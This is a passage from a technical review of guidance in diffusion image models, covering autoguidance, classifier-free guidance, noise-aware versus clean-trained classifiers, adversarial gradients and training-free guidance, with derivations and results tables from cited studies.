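Limiting autoguidance to an interval of noise levels made results somewhat worse, which suggests that autoguidance helps at every noise level. Adaloglou and colleagues, however, improved FD-DINOv2 from 46.5 to 43.8 by guiding only during the middle steps. Their weak model differed from the strong one only in training time.

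There is good evidence that autoguidance preserves variety at small weights. In *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, autoguidance at w = 1.4 improved FID from 3.25 to 2.26 while precision stayed at 0.82 and recall at 0.57. Larger weights can reduce variety. In *Sampling 3D Molecular Conformers with Diffusion Transformers* (2025), which applies autoguidance to the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, stronger guidance raised precision but could lower recall.

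### The two models need the same weaknesses

Karras and colleagues tested this condition by damaging EDM2-S, which has an FID of 2.56 when undamaged. In one test they used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The FID was 4.98 with 5% dropout and 15.00 with 10%, but using the 10% version to guide the 5% version at w = 2.25 brought it down to 2.55. In another test they added extra noise to the network's input. The FID was 3.96 when they raised the noise level by 10% and 9.73 when they raised it by 20%, but using the 20% version to guide the 10% version at w = 2.00 brought it down to 2.56.

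When one model had dropout and the other had extra noise, guidance did not help. The best setting was w = 1, at which the weaker model has no effect.

A short calculation accounts for much of this. Let the strong estimate be the exact one plus an error e, and the weak estimate the exact one plus k·e. The error of the guided estimate is then

(w − (w − 1)·k)·e

which is zero at w = k/(k − 1). Adaloglou and colleagues derive an equivalent rule and summarise the requirement as "same error but stronger". If the weak model's error is twice as large, the best weight is 2, close to the best weights in both tests, where the weak model had twice the damage. At w = 4 the error becomes −2e, twice as large as without guidance and in the opposite direction.

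If the weak model's errors are in different directions from the strong model's, no guidance weight produces the correct distribution. Suppose the true variance is 1 in each of two directions. The strong model has variances of 1.2 and 1, and the weak model has variances of 1 and 1.5. At w = 2 the deterministic sampler produces variances of 1.44 and 0.67, so guidance enlarges the strong model's error in the first direction and adds a new one in the second.

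Real models also differ for random reasons, such as their initial parameters and the order of their training data. Karras and colleagues therefore expect guidance to work only if the gap in quality is large enough to outweigh these differences. In their experiments, weakening a finished, undamaged model with artificial corruptions did not work, and neither did reducing the numerical precision of a model that already ran at low precision. A penalty on large network parameters worked better. Adaloglou and colleagues used this penalty and very little training to obtain a weak model. Guiding with it lowered FD-DINOv2 from 112.2 to 43.9, nearly as far as guiding with a smaller, less-trained model (42.1).

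Large weights still degrade samples. In a toy example with three data points, Adaloglou and colleagues saw samples move closer to the data as the weight rose, until the sampling paths became unstable. With EDM2-XXL, high weights produced artifacts and oversaturated colours, though the images kept their composition better than under CFG.

### Does guidance correct errors?

Backour and colleagues dispute that guidance works by making the estimates more accurate. They added noise to real images and measured how far the guided estimate was from the clean image. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the recommended CFG weight of 4.5 increased the squared error at every step, by up to four times. For most of the models and guidance methods they tested, the estimates were most accurate at a weight of 1 or less. The weaker models used to guide EDM2-S repeated an estimated 55–67% of its error. Extrapolation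 can reduce the squared error only if this figure exceeds 100%.

In their alternative explanation, guidance restores variance that one-step clean estimates lack. Each estimate is an average, so the estimates vary less than real images do. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the calculated w at which guided estimates vary as much as the data is 7.44, and the published default is 7.5. Across eleven models for images, video, sound and motion, the rank correlation between calculated and published weights was 0.96.

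The condition for matching the variance is a quadratic equation in w that often has one positive and one negative solution. When it does, guidance should work in both directions. Backour and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a model trained on Creative Commons images. Guiding either model away from the other improved both FID and FD-DINOv2, which is hard to explain if one model simply makes larger versions of the other's errors. However, guidance did not work in both directions for every pair of models.

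The rise in average error is limited evidence against the density-ratio explanation, which concerns the unlikely images that a sampler reaches. Noisy versions of real images seldom include these, so guidance could correct the rare cases while making the typical estimate worse. *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured errors during generation, as distances in Inception features from the exact answer for the training set. Both kinds of guidance reduced the error, CFG mainly at high noise and autoguidance mainly at low noise. The two studies use different inputs and distances, so they don't settle which explanation is right.

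### Weakening a model without training another

Developers of large image generators rarely publish early snapshots, and the training data may change partway through training, so even an available snapshot may not have learned the same task. *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025) therefore makes a weak model at each step by skipping random blocks of the network. *Concept Guidance* skips a weighted combination of layers that depends on the concept the user wants to control. *In-situ Autoguidance* runs the same network a second time with dropout turned on. This approach warrants caution because Karras and colleagues had no success with artificial corruptions.

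Other methods alter attention, the mechanism by which each part of an image uses information from the other parts. In selected layers, perturbed-attention guidance makes each part attend only to itself, and smoothed energy guidance blurs the attention. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) points out that the choice of layers is ad hoc in both methods.

Adaloglou and colleagues weaken the model in a more predictable way by running it separately on four overlapping crops of the image. The combined result lacks information about how distant parts relate, so guiding away from it makes the whole image more coherent. Their best version applies guidance only where the crops overlap. On EDM2-S, it lowered FD-DINOv2 from 112 to 53.4 and avoided oversaturation on average. Guiding with an earlier snapshot of the model gave 46.5, and combining the two methods gave 40.9.

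A developer who can do more training can instead train a model to correct the original model's predictions. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) does this and achieves a lower FID on ImageNet without labels than autoguidance's 9.37.

### Combining it with CFG

Text-to-image models still depend on CFG, and Yuan and colleagues used two-dimensional experiments to investigate why. With 4 intricately shaped classes and a well-trained model, CFG lost parts of the requested class while autoguidance kept them. With 24 simple classes and an eighth of the training, autoguidance left samples outside the data or in the wrong class, and CFG corrected these errors. They conclude that CFG is better at reaching the right class and autoguidance is better at refining details within it.

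Their method, segmented guidance, therefore uses CFG at high noise and switches to a layer-skipping weak model at low noise. It needs only two network runs per step, like CFG. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,000 captions:

| Guidance | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 4.98 |
| CFG | 29.20 | 5.28 |
| Layer skipping | 27.30 | 5.71 |
| Segmented | 29.74 | 5.72 |

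At high noise, CFG mainly destroys variety. Neither score measures variety, so the table cannot show this loss, which may explain why using CFG at high noise seems to contradict the evidence for guidance intervals.

Karras and colleagues combined CFG with autoguidance in the base model of DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image generator. Its two later stages, which enlarge the picture, always used CFG. Shifting the weight from CFG to autoguidance preserved more of the picture's style and complexity, but they judged this only from example images.

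### Better modelled, not better rated

The log-ratio in autoguidance is also a rating. It is high for images that the stronger model, because of its extra training or capacity, gives more probability than the weaker one does. Nobody has to label images as attractive or train a separate model to judge them, so there are no mistakes in such a model to exploit. However, the ratio can't be used to add a new request, because both models already have the same caption and their difference mostly reflects how well each has learned to draw it.

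Autoguidance can still fail at high weights, even though it uses no model trained to judge samples. CFG's log-ratio has an upper bound when its denoisers are exact, but the log-ratio of two separately learned densities has no such guarantee. For example, if both models are Gaussian with the same centre, and the strong model's variance in some direction is 1.2 while the weak model's is 1, the log-ratio grows with the square of the distance from the centre. The tilted distribution then has variance 1/(1 − w/6) in that direction, which is 2 at w = 3, and the distribution doesn't exist for w ≥ 6. Autoguidance therefore relies on the weaker model spreading its probability more widely than the strong model in every direction that matters.

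## Why scorers trained only on clean images fail sooner

Steering an already trained model towards something it was not trained to follow requires a separate scorer, because autoguidance cannot add a new request. Most published classifiers and CLIP models were trained only on clean images, which makes them noise-unaware. A noise-aware scorer is trained on images with the same noise that the diffusion process adds.

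A scorer trained only on clean images gives ratings that carry little information for most of the generation process, because the image is still noisy and looks nothing like the scorer's training data. Its ratings can also change sharply after a tiny change to the image, even when the image is clean, so following the gradient can raise the rating without adding anything recognisable. Denoising the image before rating it helps with the unfamiliar input, but the scorer remains just as sensitive to small changes.

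### Ratings of noisy images

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained the same small network twice to recognise the label "female" in CelebA photographs, once on clean images and once on noisy ones. They then tested both versions on increasingly noisy images. The classifier trained on clean images fell to random guessing before step 100 of 400. In their schedule, σ ≈ 0.54 at step 100, which is close to the typical spread of the pixel values. Generation starts at σ ≈ 7.5, so this classifier is guessing for more than three quarters of the steps, including those that determine the layout.

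Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) had already tested how such guesses affect guided samples in *GradCheck*. Each of their images shows one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. The clean-trained classifier correctly identified 99.2% of clean images but only 26.7% of noisy ones, where chance would give 25%. The noise-aware classifier correctly identified 64.1% of noisy images, a good result because the noisiest ones show no visible structure.

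They rescaled the gradients so that guidance from both classifiers was equally strong. With the noise-aware classifier, the FID was 26.6, and the classifier recognised the requested ball in 96.9% of the samples. With the clean-trained classifier, the FID was 126.5, and the classifier recognised the ball in only 15.6%. Each classifier scored the samples it had guided, so guidance from the clean-trained one failed to raise even that classifier's own score, which rules out exploitation. The experiment used only 64 images per setting, but the gap is very large.

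The clean-trained classifier failed because its successive gradients were almost orthogonal, as random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are, while the noise-aware classifier's gradients pointed in similar directions. A hundred steps of length 1 in the same direction move an image by 100, but a hundred mutually orthogonal steps move it by only 10, and in no useful direction.

In *Towards Practical Plug-and-Play Diffusion Models*, Go, Lee and colleagues (2022) found a milder failure on ImageNet. They guided an unconditional model with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at a guidance scale of 7.5, using a deterministic sampler with 25 steps and a stochastic one with 250.

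| Guiding classifier | FID, 25 steps | IS, 25 steps | FID, 250 steps | IS, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.24 | 34.53 | 28.97 | 40.34 |
| Clean-trained | 38.74 | 33.95 | 29.03 | 39.79 |
| One noise-aware classifier | 30.42 | 43.05 | 38.15 | 31.29 |
| Five noise-aware classifiers | 19.98 | 74.78 | 16.37 | 81.47 |

The clean-trained classifier left the samples almost as they would have been without guidance. Its confidence in the requested class stayed low throughout generation.

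Training on noisy images does not always solve the problem. With 250 steps, guidance from the single noise-aware classifier produced worse images than no guidance. Go and colleagues argue that recognising objects at every noise level is too hard for one such network, so they trained five copies, each for a fifth of the noise steps. The low-noise copies recognised a husky by its eyes and coat, while the high-noise copies used its overall shape. When one low-noise copy guided the whole process, it produced hairy texture without a dog, while a high-noise copy produced a husky-like shape without detail. Network size also matters. A single noise-aware ResNet-152, a larger version of the same design, reached an FID of 22.75 with 250 steps.

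An overconfident scorer can also provide too little guidance. For a classifier with two classes, the gradient of log p is proportional to 1 − p, so at 99.9% confidence it is a thousandth of its largest value. *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization* (2025) reports this problem with off-the-shelf classifiers. The most confident quarter of samples had near-perfect confidence through most of the process, so the gradient vanished early and the remaining steps were practically unguided.

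### Evidence in favour of clean-trained classifiers

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a more favourable result for clean-trained scorers in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*. They guided a class-conditional ImageNet model at 128 × 128 pixels. An ordinary ResNet gave an FID of 8.61 when it rated the noisy image and 7.17 when it rated the one-step clean estimate. Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier gave 8.27.

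Ma and colleagues attribute this to calibration, or how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. The noise-aware classifier was better calibrated than the ResNet in the last 50 of 250 steps but worse calibrated in the earlier, noisier steps. Using the ResNet first and the noise-aware classifier for the last 50 steps lowered the FID to 6.94.

There are two reasons for caution. The diffusion model already received the class label, so even an uninformative classifier could do little damage. The noise-aware classifier also seems to have performed below its best. These scores come from 10,000 images, and FID is higher with fewer images. For Ma and colleagues' improved method, the score fell from 5.19 with 10,000 images to between 2.19 and 2.36 with 50,000. Dhariwal and Nichol's published score with 50,000 images is 2.97. If the difference were similar for their classifier,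 its score with 10,000 images would be near 6, well below 8.27. Still, the result shows that a clean-trained classifier can be useful when it rates a denoised image and the diffusion model already knows the class.

### Adversarial gradients

A classifier can tolerate random noise and still be easy to mislead, because a gradient coordinates the changes to all the pixels so that they push the rating in the same direction. Suppose a scorer's rating is a weighted sum of 12,288 pixel values, with weights of +0.1 and −0.1 in no visible pattern. Random changes of about 0.01 per pixel mostly cancel and typically move the rating by 0.11. If every change of 0.01 instead has the same sign as its weight, the rating rises by 12.3. If the rating is the log odds that the image shows a corgi, this multiplies the odds by more than 200,000, although nobody could see the change in the image.

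This is an adversarial gradient, a direction that raises the rating without giving the image more of what the rating is meant to measure. Noise-aware classifiers can also produce such gradients, because they too can ignore most of an image, as Dieleman notes in *Guidance*.

In their CelebA experiments, Vaeth and colleagues measured how abruptly the two classifiers' outputs change. They added the same noise pattern to a photograph at two neighbouring strengths and divided the change in the classifier's raw outputs by the change in the image. They did the same for the gradients, and the clean-trained classifier was far more sensitive in both tests.

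These tests used noisy images, so on their own they cannot separate the effects of a rough scorer from those of an unfamiliar input. When the clean-trained classifier rated one-step estimates of the clean image instead, its accuracy recovered to a high level, but its gradients remained less stable than those of the noise-aware classifier. This comparison still does not fully separate the two effects, because the gradients also pass through the denoiser, which may add instability.

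Shen and colleagues compared classifiers by starting with a random background and following each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps towards the ImageNet class "cock" or "goldfinch", without a diffusion model. The accumulated changes resembled the target bird when the classifier was noise-aware, but showed nothing recognisable when it was an ordinary ResNet-50. A classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks gave more vivid pictures than either, so training on noise seems to remove only part of the problem. The evidence is visual and covers only two classes, and a random background is unlike the photographs that ResNet-50 was trained on.

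Shen and colleagues' failed attempt to generate an indigo bunting is better evidence of adversarial gradients in actual guidance. The clean-trained ResNet-50 rated one-step clean estimates, which contain little noise late in generation. The researchers compared its loss at each step with its loss on 100 real photographs of indigo buntings from the training set. The loss during generation fluctuated at high noise and then dropped quickly. The rating thus rose without the bird appearing, whereas in the sports-ball experiment it never rose.

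### How averaging over noise smooths a scorer

Shen and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why noise-aware scorers have smoother gradients. Take any loss ℓ whose absolute value never exceeds C, however jagged it is, and average it over noisy copies of the input:

ℓ_σ(x) = E[ℓ(x + σε)]

where ε is standard normal noise. The slope of this average in any direction is at most

C·√(2/π) / σ

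Moving x slightly has the same effect as moving the centre of the noise, so we can differentiate the Gaussian instead of ℓ. This gives a slope of E[ℓ(x + σε)·ε_u]/σ, where ε_u is the component of ε in the chosen direction u. Since |ℓ| is at most C, the slope cannot exceed C·E|ε_u|/σ. Because ε_u is a standard normal variable, its average absolute value is √(2/π), and the bound is about 0.80·C/σ.

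The worst case is a loss that jumps from −C to C at a single boundary, where its slope is infinite. Averaging turns the jump into a smooth ramp whose steepest slope equals the bound.

The proof also limits how fast the gradient itself can change. Shen and colleagues state this limit as 2C/σ, but the integral in their proof works out to 2C/σ². For C = 1, the limits are:

| Noise level σ | Largest slope | Largest rate of change of the gradient |
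|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 20,000 |

Without averaging, there is no limit at any noise level. A gradient that changes quickly also requires smaller sampling steps, because classifier guidance approximates the log-probability as linear within each step. Shen and colleagues prove a related bound for a deterministic sampler, in which the numerical error can grow with the roughness of the guidance.

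The protection disappears as the noise does, so near the end of generation a noise-aware scorer may be almost as rough as a clean-trained one. But guidance can also move the image less at that stage. For each unit drop in the noise level σ, the deterministic sampler moves the image by w·σ times the scorer's gradient. If the slope is at most 0.8/σ, the two factors of σ cancel, and guidance moves the image by at most 0.8·w per unit of σ. From σ = 0.1 down to zero, the total distance is at most 0.8 at w = 10, or about 0.007 per pixel value when spread evenly over 12,288 values. Changes this small are invisible, although the weighted-sum example suggests that they can be enough to inflate a rating. Visible damage requires larger changes, which a clean-trained scorer can cause at high noise because its slope has no limit there.

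This argument depends on two assumptions that do not hold exactly for real classifiers. The usual classifier loss, −log p, grows without bound as p approaches zero. A trained classifier also only approximates an average over noise, and that average differs from the one in the proof.

### What an ideal noise-aware scorer would compute

An ideal noise-aware classifier would output the average E[f(x₀) | x], where f(x₀) is the label's probability for a clean image x₀. Differentiating this average, in the same way as in the derivation of Tweedie's formula, gives

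∇ E[f(x₀) | x] = E[f(x₀)·(x₀ − x̂₀) | x] / σ²

Each term on the right is the difference between a plausible clean image and the average of all of them, weighted by the label's probability for that image. In the earlier case of two equally likely clean images, A and B, with label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gradient is 0.2·(A − B)/σ², which points from B towards A.

The gradient of an ideal noise-aware classifier would combine differences between realistic images, so it could not contain a pattern that appears in no plausible image. This is why accumulated gradients from a noise-aware classifier can resemble the target. A classifier trained only on clean images has no such restriction, because its training determines how it rates photographs but leaves its ratings of everything else largely to chance, including the small patterns that a gradient can exploit.

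Real noise-aware classifiers fall short of this ideal because they learn from a finite number of noisy images and, like any other classifier, can take shortcuts. Shen and colleagues conclude that all training-based gradient guidance is still subject to adversarial gradients, and they expect additional adversarial training to improve the guidance.

### Noise-aware scorers at large weights

Dhariwal and Nichol gave early evidence that noise-aware guidance tolerates large weights, reporting that they could raise the classifier scale tenfold "without obtaining adversarial examples". Their classifier used the half of the diffusion network that compresses the image, and they randomly cropped its noisy training images to reduce overfitting.

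Their measurements support the claim for the weights they tried. On the unconditional model, both precision and FID improved when w rose from 1 to 10. Meaningless patterns that satisfied the classifier would probably have lowered precision. But they did not search systematically for adversarial examples or test a clean-trained classifier at the same weights, so the experiment does not show how much of this tolerance for high weights came from training on noise.

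Their classifier still overrated the unconvincing samples at w = 1, so training on noisy images does not guarantee accurate ratings. A larger weight reduced the mismatch in that experiment.

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to captions by training a version of CLIP on noisy images. CLIP converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and rates the match by their dot product. People had already used the public CLIP, trained on clean images, for guidance, but recognisable pictures typically required extra loss terms and random alterations of the image before rating. Nichol and colleagues compared a popular program of this kind with guidance by their noise-trained CLIP at a fixed scale of 15, and judged their own images to be of equal or higher quality without the extra measures.

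The comparison favours noise-aware training but does not isolate its effect, because the two systems differed in more than the scorer. The public CLIP guided a diffusion model that produced 256 × 256 pixel images directly, while the noise-aware CLIP guided a 64 × 64 model whose output a second diffusion model enlarged. The comparison also included only one guidance scale for the noise-aware CLIP.

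### People disagreed with the noise-aware CLIP

Nichol and colleagues also compared their noise-aware CLIP with classifier-free guidance on the main GLIDE model. At the same FID, CLIP guidance could raise the CLIP score much further. They suspected that the guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used for scoring, so they asked people to compare the images.

The raters saw two images at a time and chose the more realistic one or the one that matched the caption better. Nichol and colleagues first used these choices to find the best scale for each method, which was 2 for CLIP guidance and w = 3 for CFG. They then converted 1,000 comparisons for each question into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players.

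| Guidance | Realism | Match with caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| Noise-aware CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer CFG to CLIP guidance 71% of the time for realism and 62% of the time for caption match, counting a tie as half a win. Judged by CLIP score, CLIP guidance had appeared to match captions better.

The ratings only partly support Nichol and colleagues' suspicion. By the same formula, people would prefer CLIP-guided samples to unguided ones 69% of the time for caption match, but only 52% of the time for realism. The guidance therefore did improve the match with the caption, but the CLIP score exaggerated the improvement. Adversarial examples would explain the exaggeration, but so would a CLIP model that gives weight to features people care little about. Nichol and colleagues did not test the images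 for adversarial patterns directly.

Either way, training on noise did not make the scorer's ratings trustworthy under guidance. The CLIP score came from the public CLIP model, which had a different architecture from the model that guided the images and was not trained on noisy images. Exaggerated ratings can evidently carry over from one CLIP model to another, so scoring the images with a second CLIP model is a weak check.

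### Comparisons across the same range of weights

The easiest way to test whether clean-trained scorers fail sooner would be to increase the guidance weight through the same values for both kinds of scorer. Vaeth and colleagues come closest to this in their CelebA experiments, which used about 50,000 samples per setting. They measured quality by FID against real photographs of the requested class. With the noise-aware classifier, FID improved up to about w = 40 and then worsened. When the clean-trained classifier rated noisy images directly, it pushed the process so far off course that it produced no usable samples, so there was no useful range of weights.

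When the same clean-trained classifier rated one-step clean estimates, the order reversed. FID against the whole data set rose at first as the requested class came to dominate the samples, then stayed level until w exceeded about 500. This does not show that the clean-trained classifier is more robust, because the two classifiers' gradients may differ in size, and the same w would then change the samples by different amounts.

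Go and colleagues also varied the scale for both kinds of classifier on ImageNet. They tested several noise-aware classifiers at scales from 2.5 to 15, and most did best around 7.5. In a separate comparison, they tested the clean-trained ResNet-50 with one-step clean estimates. No scale they tried noticeably improved FID, Inception Score or precision, so these results can't show whether it fails at a lower scale than the noise-aware classifiers.

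In the sports-ball experiment, Vaeth and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal gradients by rescaling them to the same relative length. But they tested only one guidance strength, chosen because it worked best for the noise-aware classifier.

There is therefore strong evidence that scorers trained only on clean images fail sooner when they rate noisy images directly. When they rate denoised images, these experiments do not establish whether they fail before scorers trained on noisy images. A fair test would raise the guidance weight for each scorer until an independent judge finds that both sets of images match the request equally well, and then compare the quality of the images.

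## Making clean-image scorers usable, and what remains broken

Most methods that use a scorer trained on clean images apply it to the denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean image. They then work backwards through the scorer and the denoiser to find which change to the noisy sample would raise the rating. This is called training-free guidance because neither network needs further training, but it introduces an error of its own.

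### Rating an average image

Guidance requires the average rating of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, but as Shen and colleagues point out, training-free guidance computes the rating of their average. The two are equal when the rating is linear, as in the earlier example with r(x) = x, but can otherwise differ greatly.

In the earlier data set of −1 and +1, a noisy value of 0 makes both equally likely, so the estimate is 0, which never occurs in the data. If the rating is −(x² − 1)², both possible clean values get the top rating of 0, but the estimate is rated −1. If the rating is instead −x², the estimate is rated too high, getting the top rating of 0 although both clean values are rated −1.

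The first scorer gives every clean value the same rating, so guidance should do nothing. But at x = 0.5 and σ = 1, the estimate is 0.46, and the gradient of its rating with respect to x is 1.14, while the score function is only −0.04. At w = 1, the scorer pushes the sample towards +1 about thirty times as hard as the diffusion model pushes it back.

Blurry estimates of photographs cause a similar problem. Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *TFG* that a scorer is trained on few such images, so its gradient on them is unstable.

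Working backwards through the denoiser offers some protection. With an exact denoiser, the gradient is

∇ r(x̂₀) = Cov[x₀ | x]·g / σ²

where g is the scorer's own gradient at the estimate, and the covariance matrix describes how pixel values vary together among the plausible clean images. The matrix spreads a change to one pixel to the pixels that vary with it, and it removes any pattern along which the plausible images do not vary.

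Some methods save memory and time by not taking the gradient through the denoiser. Shen and colleagues tried one on human motion, with a loss that depended only on the person's position in the last frame. The gradient changed only that frame, and the person did not reach the target. On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues reached 65.8% accuracy when they took the gradient through the denoiser and 36.2% when they did not.

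### Random crops and other alterations

Early CLIP-guided programs rated randomly altered copies of the image to make the scorer less sensitive to tiny patterns. In the earlier weighted-sum example, shifting the image by one pixel leaves only about half of the changes with the same sign as their weights, so their typical effect on the rating falls from 12.3 to 0.11. A picture of a corgi still shows a corgi after the shift, so averaging the gradient over many such copies favours changes that do not depend on exact positions. Real image classifiers already tolerate small shifts to some extent, so some adversarial patterns may also survive.

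Shen and colleagues make altered copies of the estimate by shifting, resizing, recolouring and partly covering it. With ten copies, the accumulated gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 began to show the colour and shape of the target bird. The copies add little time because only the scorer processes them. Ten copies raised the time per step from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, and thirty raised it to 0.625.

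A related remedy is to add random noise to the estimate and average over the noisy copies, but Shen and colleagues argue that images have too many dimensions for a practical number of copies to give a good average. Ye and colleagues found that one copy worked as well as four, and concluded that the benefit comes from the noise itself rather than from an accurate average. Their result would also fit Shen and colleagues' argument if four copies are far too few.

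### Averaging gradients over time

To stabilize the direction of guidance, Vaeth and colleagues replace each gradient with a running average:

m ← 0.99·m + 0.01·g

If g is a constant plus independent random errors, the average eventually keeps the constant and shrinks the errors to about 7% of their size. The average starts at zero and takes 100 steps to reach 63% of a constant gradient, so guidance also stays weak at high noise, where the gradients are least reliable.

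On CelebA, this gave the clean-trained classifier an FID of 13.9 against real photographs of the requested class, better than the noise-aware classifier at any weight tested. On the sports balls, guidance lowered FID from 155.19 to 18.52. The comparison with the noise-aware classifier is encouraging, but it covers only one small network design and simple labels.

### Adjusting the step size

A fixed weight can also be too small to change a sample that starts far from the request. Shen and colleagues report that an earlier method, FreeDoM, could not produce left-facing heads in 50 steps when the unguided faces mostly looked right. They replaced its fixed weight with a version of the Polyak step size, a rule from optimization theory. The sample moves by

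η·(‖ε̂‖ / ‖g‖²)·g

where g is now the gradient with respect to the noisy sample, ‖ε̂‖ is the length of the predicted noise, and η is a constant. The length of the move is η·‖ε̂‖/‖g‖, so a gradient half as long produces a move twice as long. This helps when the rating is nearly flat, but it also amplifies small gradients that contain only errors.

The rule also changes what the weight means. Multiplying every rating by ten makes an ordinary guidance step ten times longer but makes a step under this rule ten times shorter, so the constant η is not the exponent w of a tilted distribution.

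The human-motion experiments show the effect of the step-size rule without altered copies, because their losses do not use a neural network. For the prompt "the person is jogging", the squared distance to the target fell from 34.95 with FreeDoM to 2.93, and the penalty for hitting obstacles fell from 7.83 to 1.15. On face images, Shen and colleagues combined the step-size rule with randomly altered copies. For faces that had to match a sketch, the error fell from 34.21 to 30.41 and FID from 52.18 to 41.26.

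### Adding noise back

After a guided step from σ to σ′, the sampler can add enough noise to return to σ and repeat the step. With each repetition, the scorer can influence the sample again and the denoiser can correct it again. *Universal Guidance* and FreeDoM use this technique, often called time travel. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) uses time travel instead of noisy copies, because the repetitions already average the gradient over random noise.

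Shen and colleagues prove that re-noising moves the distribution of samples back towards the correct one, because added noise makes two different samples harder to tell apart. But the guarantee is very weak for images. Two images that differ by 0.1 in each of 12,288 values are 11 units apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves them 22 standard deviations apart and still easy to distinguish. The case for re-noising therefore rests on experiments, and Ye and colleagues found that repeating it too many times, such as ten, worsened FID.

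### Projecting the estimate back towards the data

Another remedy, called MPGD-Z, passes the altered estimate through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. The reconstruction should discard changes that do not occur in real images. In Shen and colleagues' tests on text-guided faces, MPGD-Z had a better FID than FreeDoM (42.45 against 46.13). On ImageNet, however, its images tended to miss parts of the prompt. The method also needs a suitable autoencoder, and Shen and colleagues had none for human motion.

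### Optimizing the starting noise

*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) avoids the one-step estimate. Its method, DOODL, generates a complete image in 50 steps, rates it, and traces the gradient back through all the steps to the starting noise. It then adjusts the noise and generates the image again. The scorer always rates a finished image, so there is no blur, and the image it rates is the same as the one the user receives.

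Storing every intermediate result would take nearly a terabyte of memory, so DOODL uses an exactly reversible sampler and recomputes these results as needed. Memory use then no longer grows with the number of steps, but every adjustment still requires a full generation and a full backward pass. *TFG-Flow* (2025) notes that noise-optimization methods may be slower than training-free classifier guidance.

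After each adjustment, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length, since random noise in many dimensions nearly always has about the same length. The rescaled noise may still not resemble random noise. For example, a list of 12,288 ones has the typical length of about 111, but random sampling would almost never produce it.

Wallace and colleagues used classifiers to steer Stable Diffusion towards bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models that were rare in its training data. The table shows how FID, computed against real photographs of each class, changed relative to unguided images.

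| Classes | One-step guidance | DOODL |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | +6.1% | −3.2% |
| Dogs | +0.27% | −5.3% |
| Aircraft | +13.7% | −0.4% |

One-step guidance made the images worse in all three cases, while DOODL improved them slightly. In a harder test, the methods had to place a particular dog from a photograph in a new scene. Most human raters judged 14% of DOODL's images successful, compared with 1% of those from one-step guidance.

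### How close to noise-aware guidance?

Ye and colleagues combined most of these remedies in one framework, TFG. Its parameters control the two kinds of gradient, the added noise and the number of repetitions, and five earlier methods correspond to particular settings of them. The tuning search starts with very weak guidance, doubles one strength at a time and keeps the best combinations. Across 16 tasks involving images, molecules and sound, TFG outperformed the best earlier method for each task by an average of 8.5%.

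The most direct comparison with noise-aware guidance uses the ten classes of CIFAR-10. A separate classifier measured accuracy.

| Training-free method | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Plain one-step guidance | 50.1% | 172 |
| TFG, no repetition | 52.0% | 91.7 |
| TFG, each step run twice | 66.8% | 88.7 |
| TFG, each step run four times | 77.1% | 73.9 |

Noise-aware guidance reached 85%. Repeating steps narrowed the gap with this method from 33 percentage points to 8, but took about four times the computation. On four ImageNet classes, running each step four times raised accuracy from 40.9% to 59.8%. On rare bird species, accuracy reached only 2.24%, compared with zero for unguided images.

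Another test by Ye and colleagues suggests that training on noise helps a scorer even when it rates only denoised images. They fixed the noise-aware classifier's noise-level input at zero and used it to rate one-step denoised estimates. The generated images were much less messy than those produced with the ordinary clean-trained classifier under the same guidance methods. The two classifiers also differed in design, so training on noise may not explain the whole improvement.

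### Accuracy can hide damage

In the CIFAR-10 table, plain one-step guidance is almost as accurate as TFG without repetition, but its FID is nearly twice as high. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, argue that images can score well on accuracy merely by fooling a classifier. They guided several ImageNet models towards 143 bird species, checked the results with a different classifier, and measured FID against real photographs of the target species.

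At an accuracy of about 26.6%, this FID was 32.9 for JiT-H, which predicts the clean image, and 38.1 for DiT, which predicts the noise. Their ordinary FIDs, measured against all of ImageNet, were almost the same, at 6.9 and 6.7. With stronger guidance, DiT's accuracy rose to 29.6%, but its ordinary FID worsened to 14.2, and many of its birds had the same pose and a dark background.

Lee and Lee attribute the difference to how each model obtains its clean estimate. A model that predicts noise computes x − σ·ε̂, which multiplies any error in the predicted noise by σ, so an error of 0.01 becomes 0.8 at σ = 80. A model that predicts the clean image directly has no such multiplier. This comparison leaves out that noise is easier to predict when the input is almost pure noise. But in a small experiment with identical networks and 512-dimensional data, 93.3% of guided samples stayed near the data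 when the network predicted clean values, and only 0.5% did when it predicted noise.

The large models differ in more than their prediction target, since JiT-H works on pixels and DiT on compressed images. DiT also had the highest precision but lower recall than JiT-H, so lost variety could explain much of the FID gap, and the gap doesn't prove that DiT's birds fooled the classifier. These experiments compare training-free methods only with one another, so they add no evidence about how those methods compare with noise-aware guidance.

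### A better gradient for the same scorer

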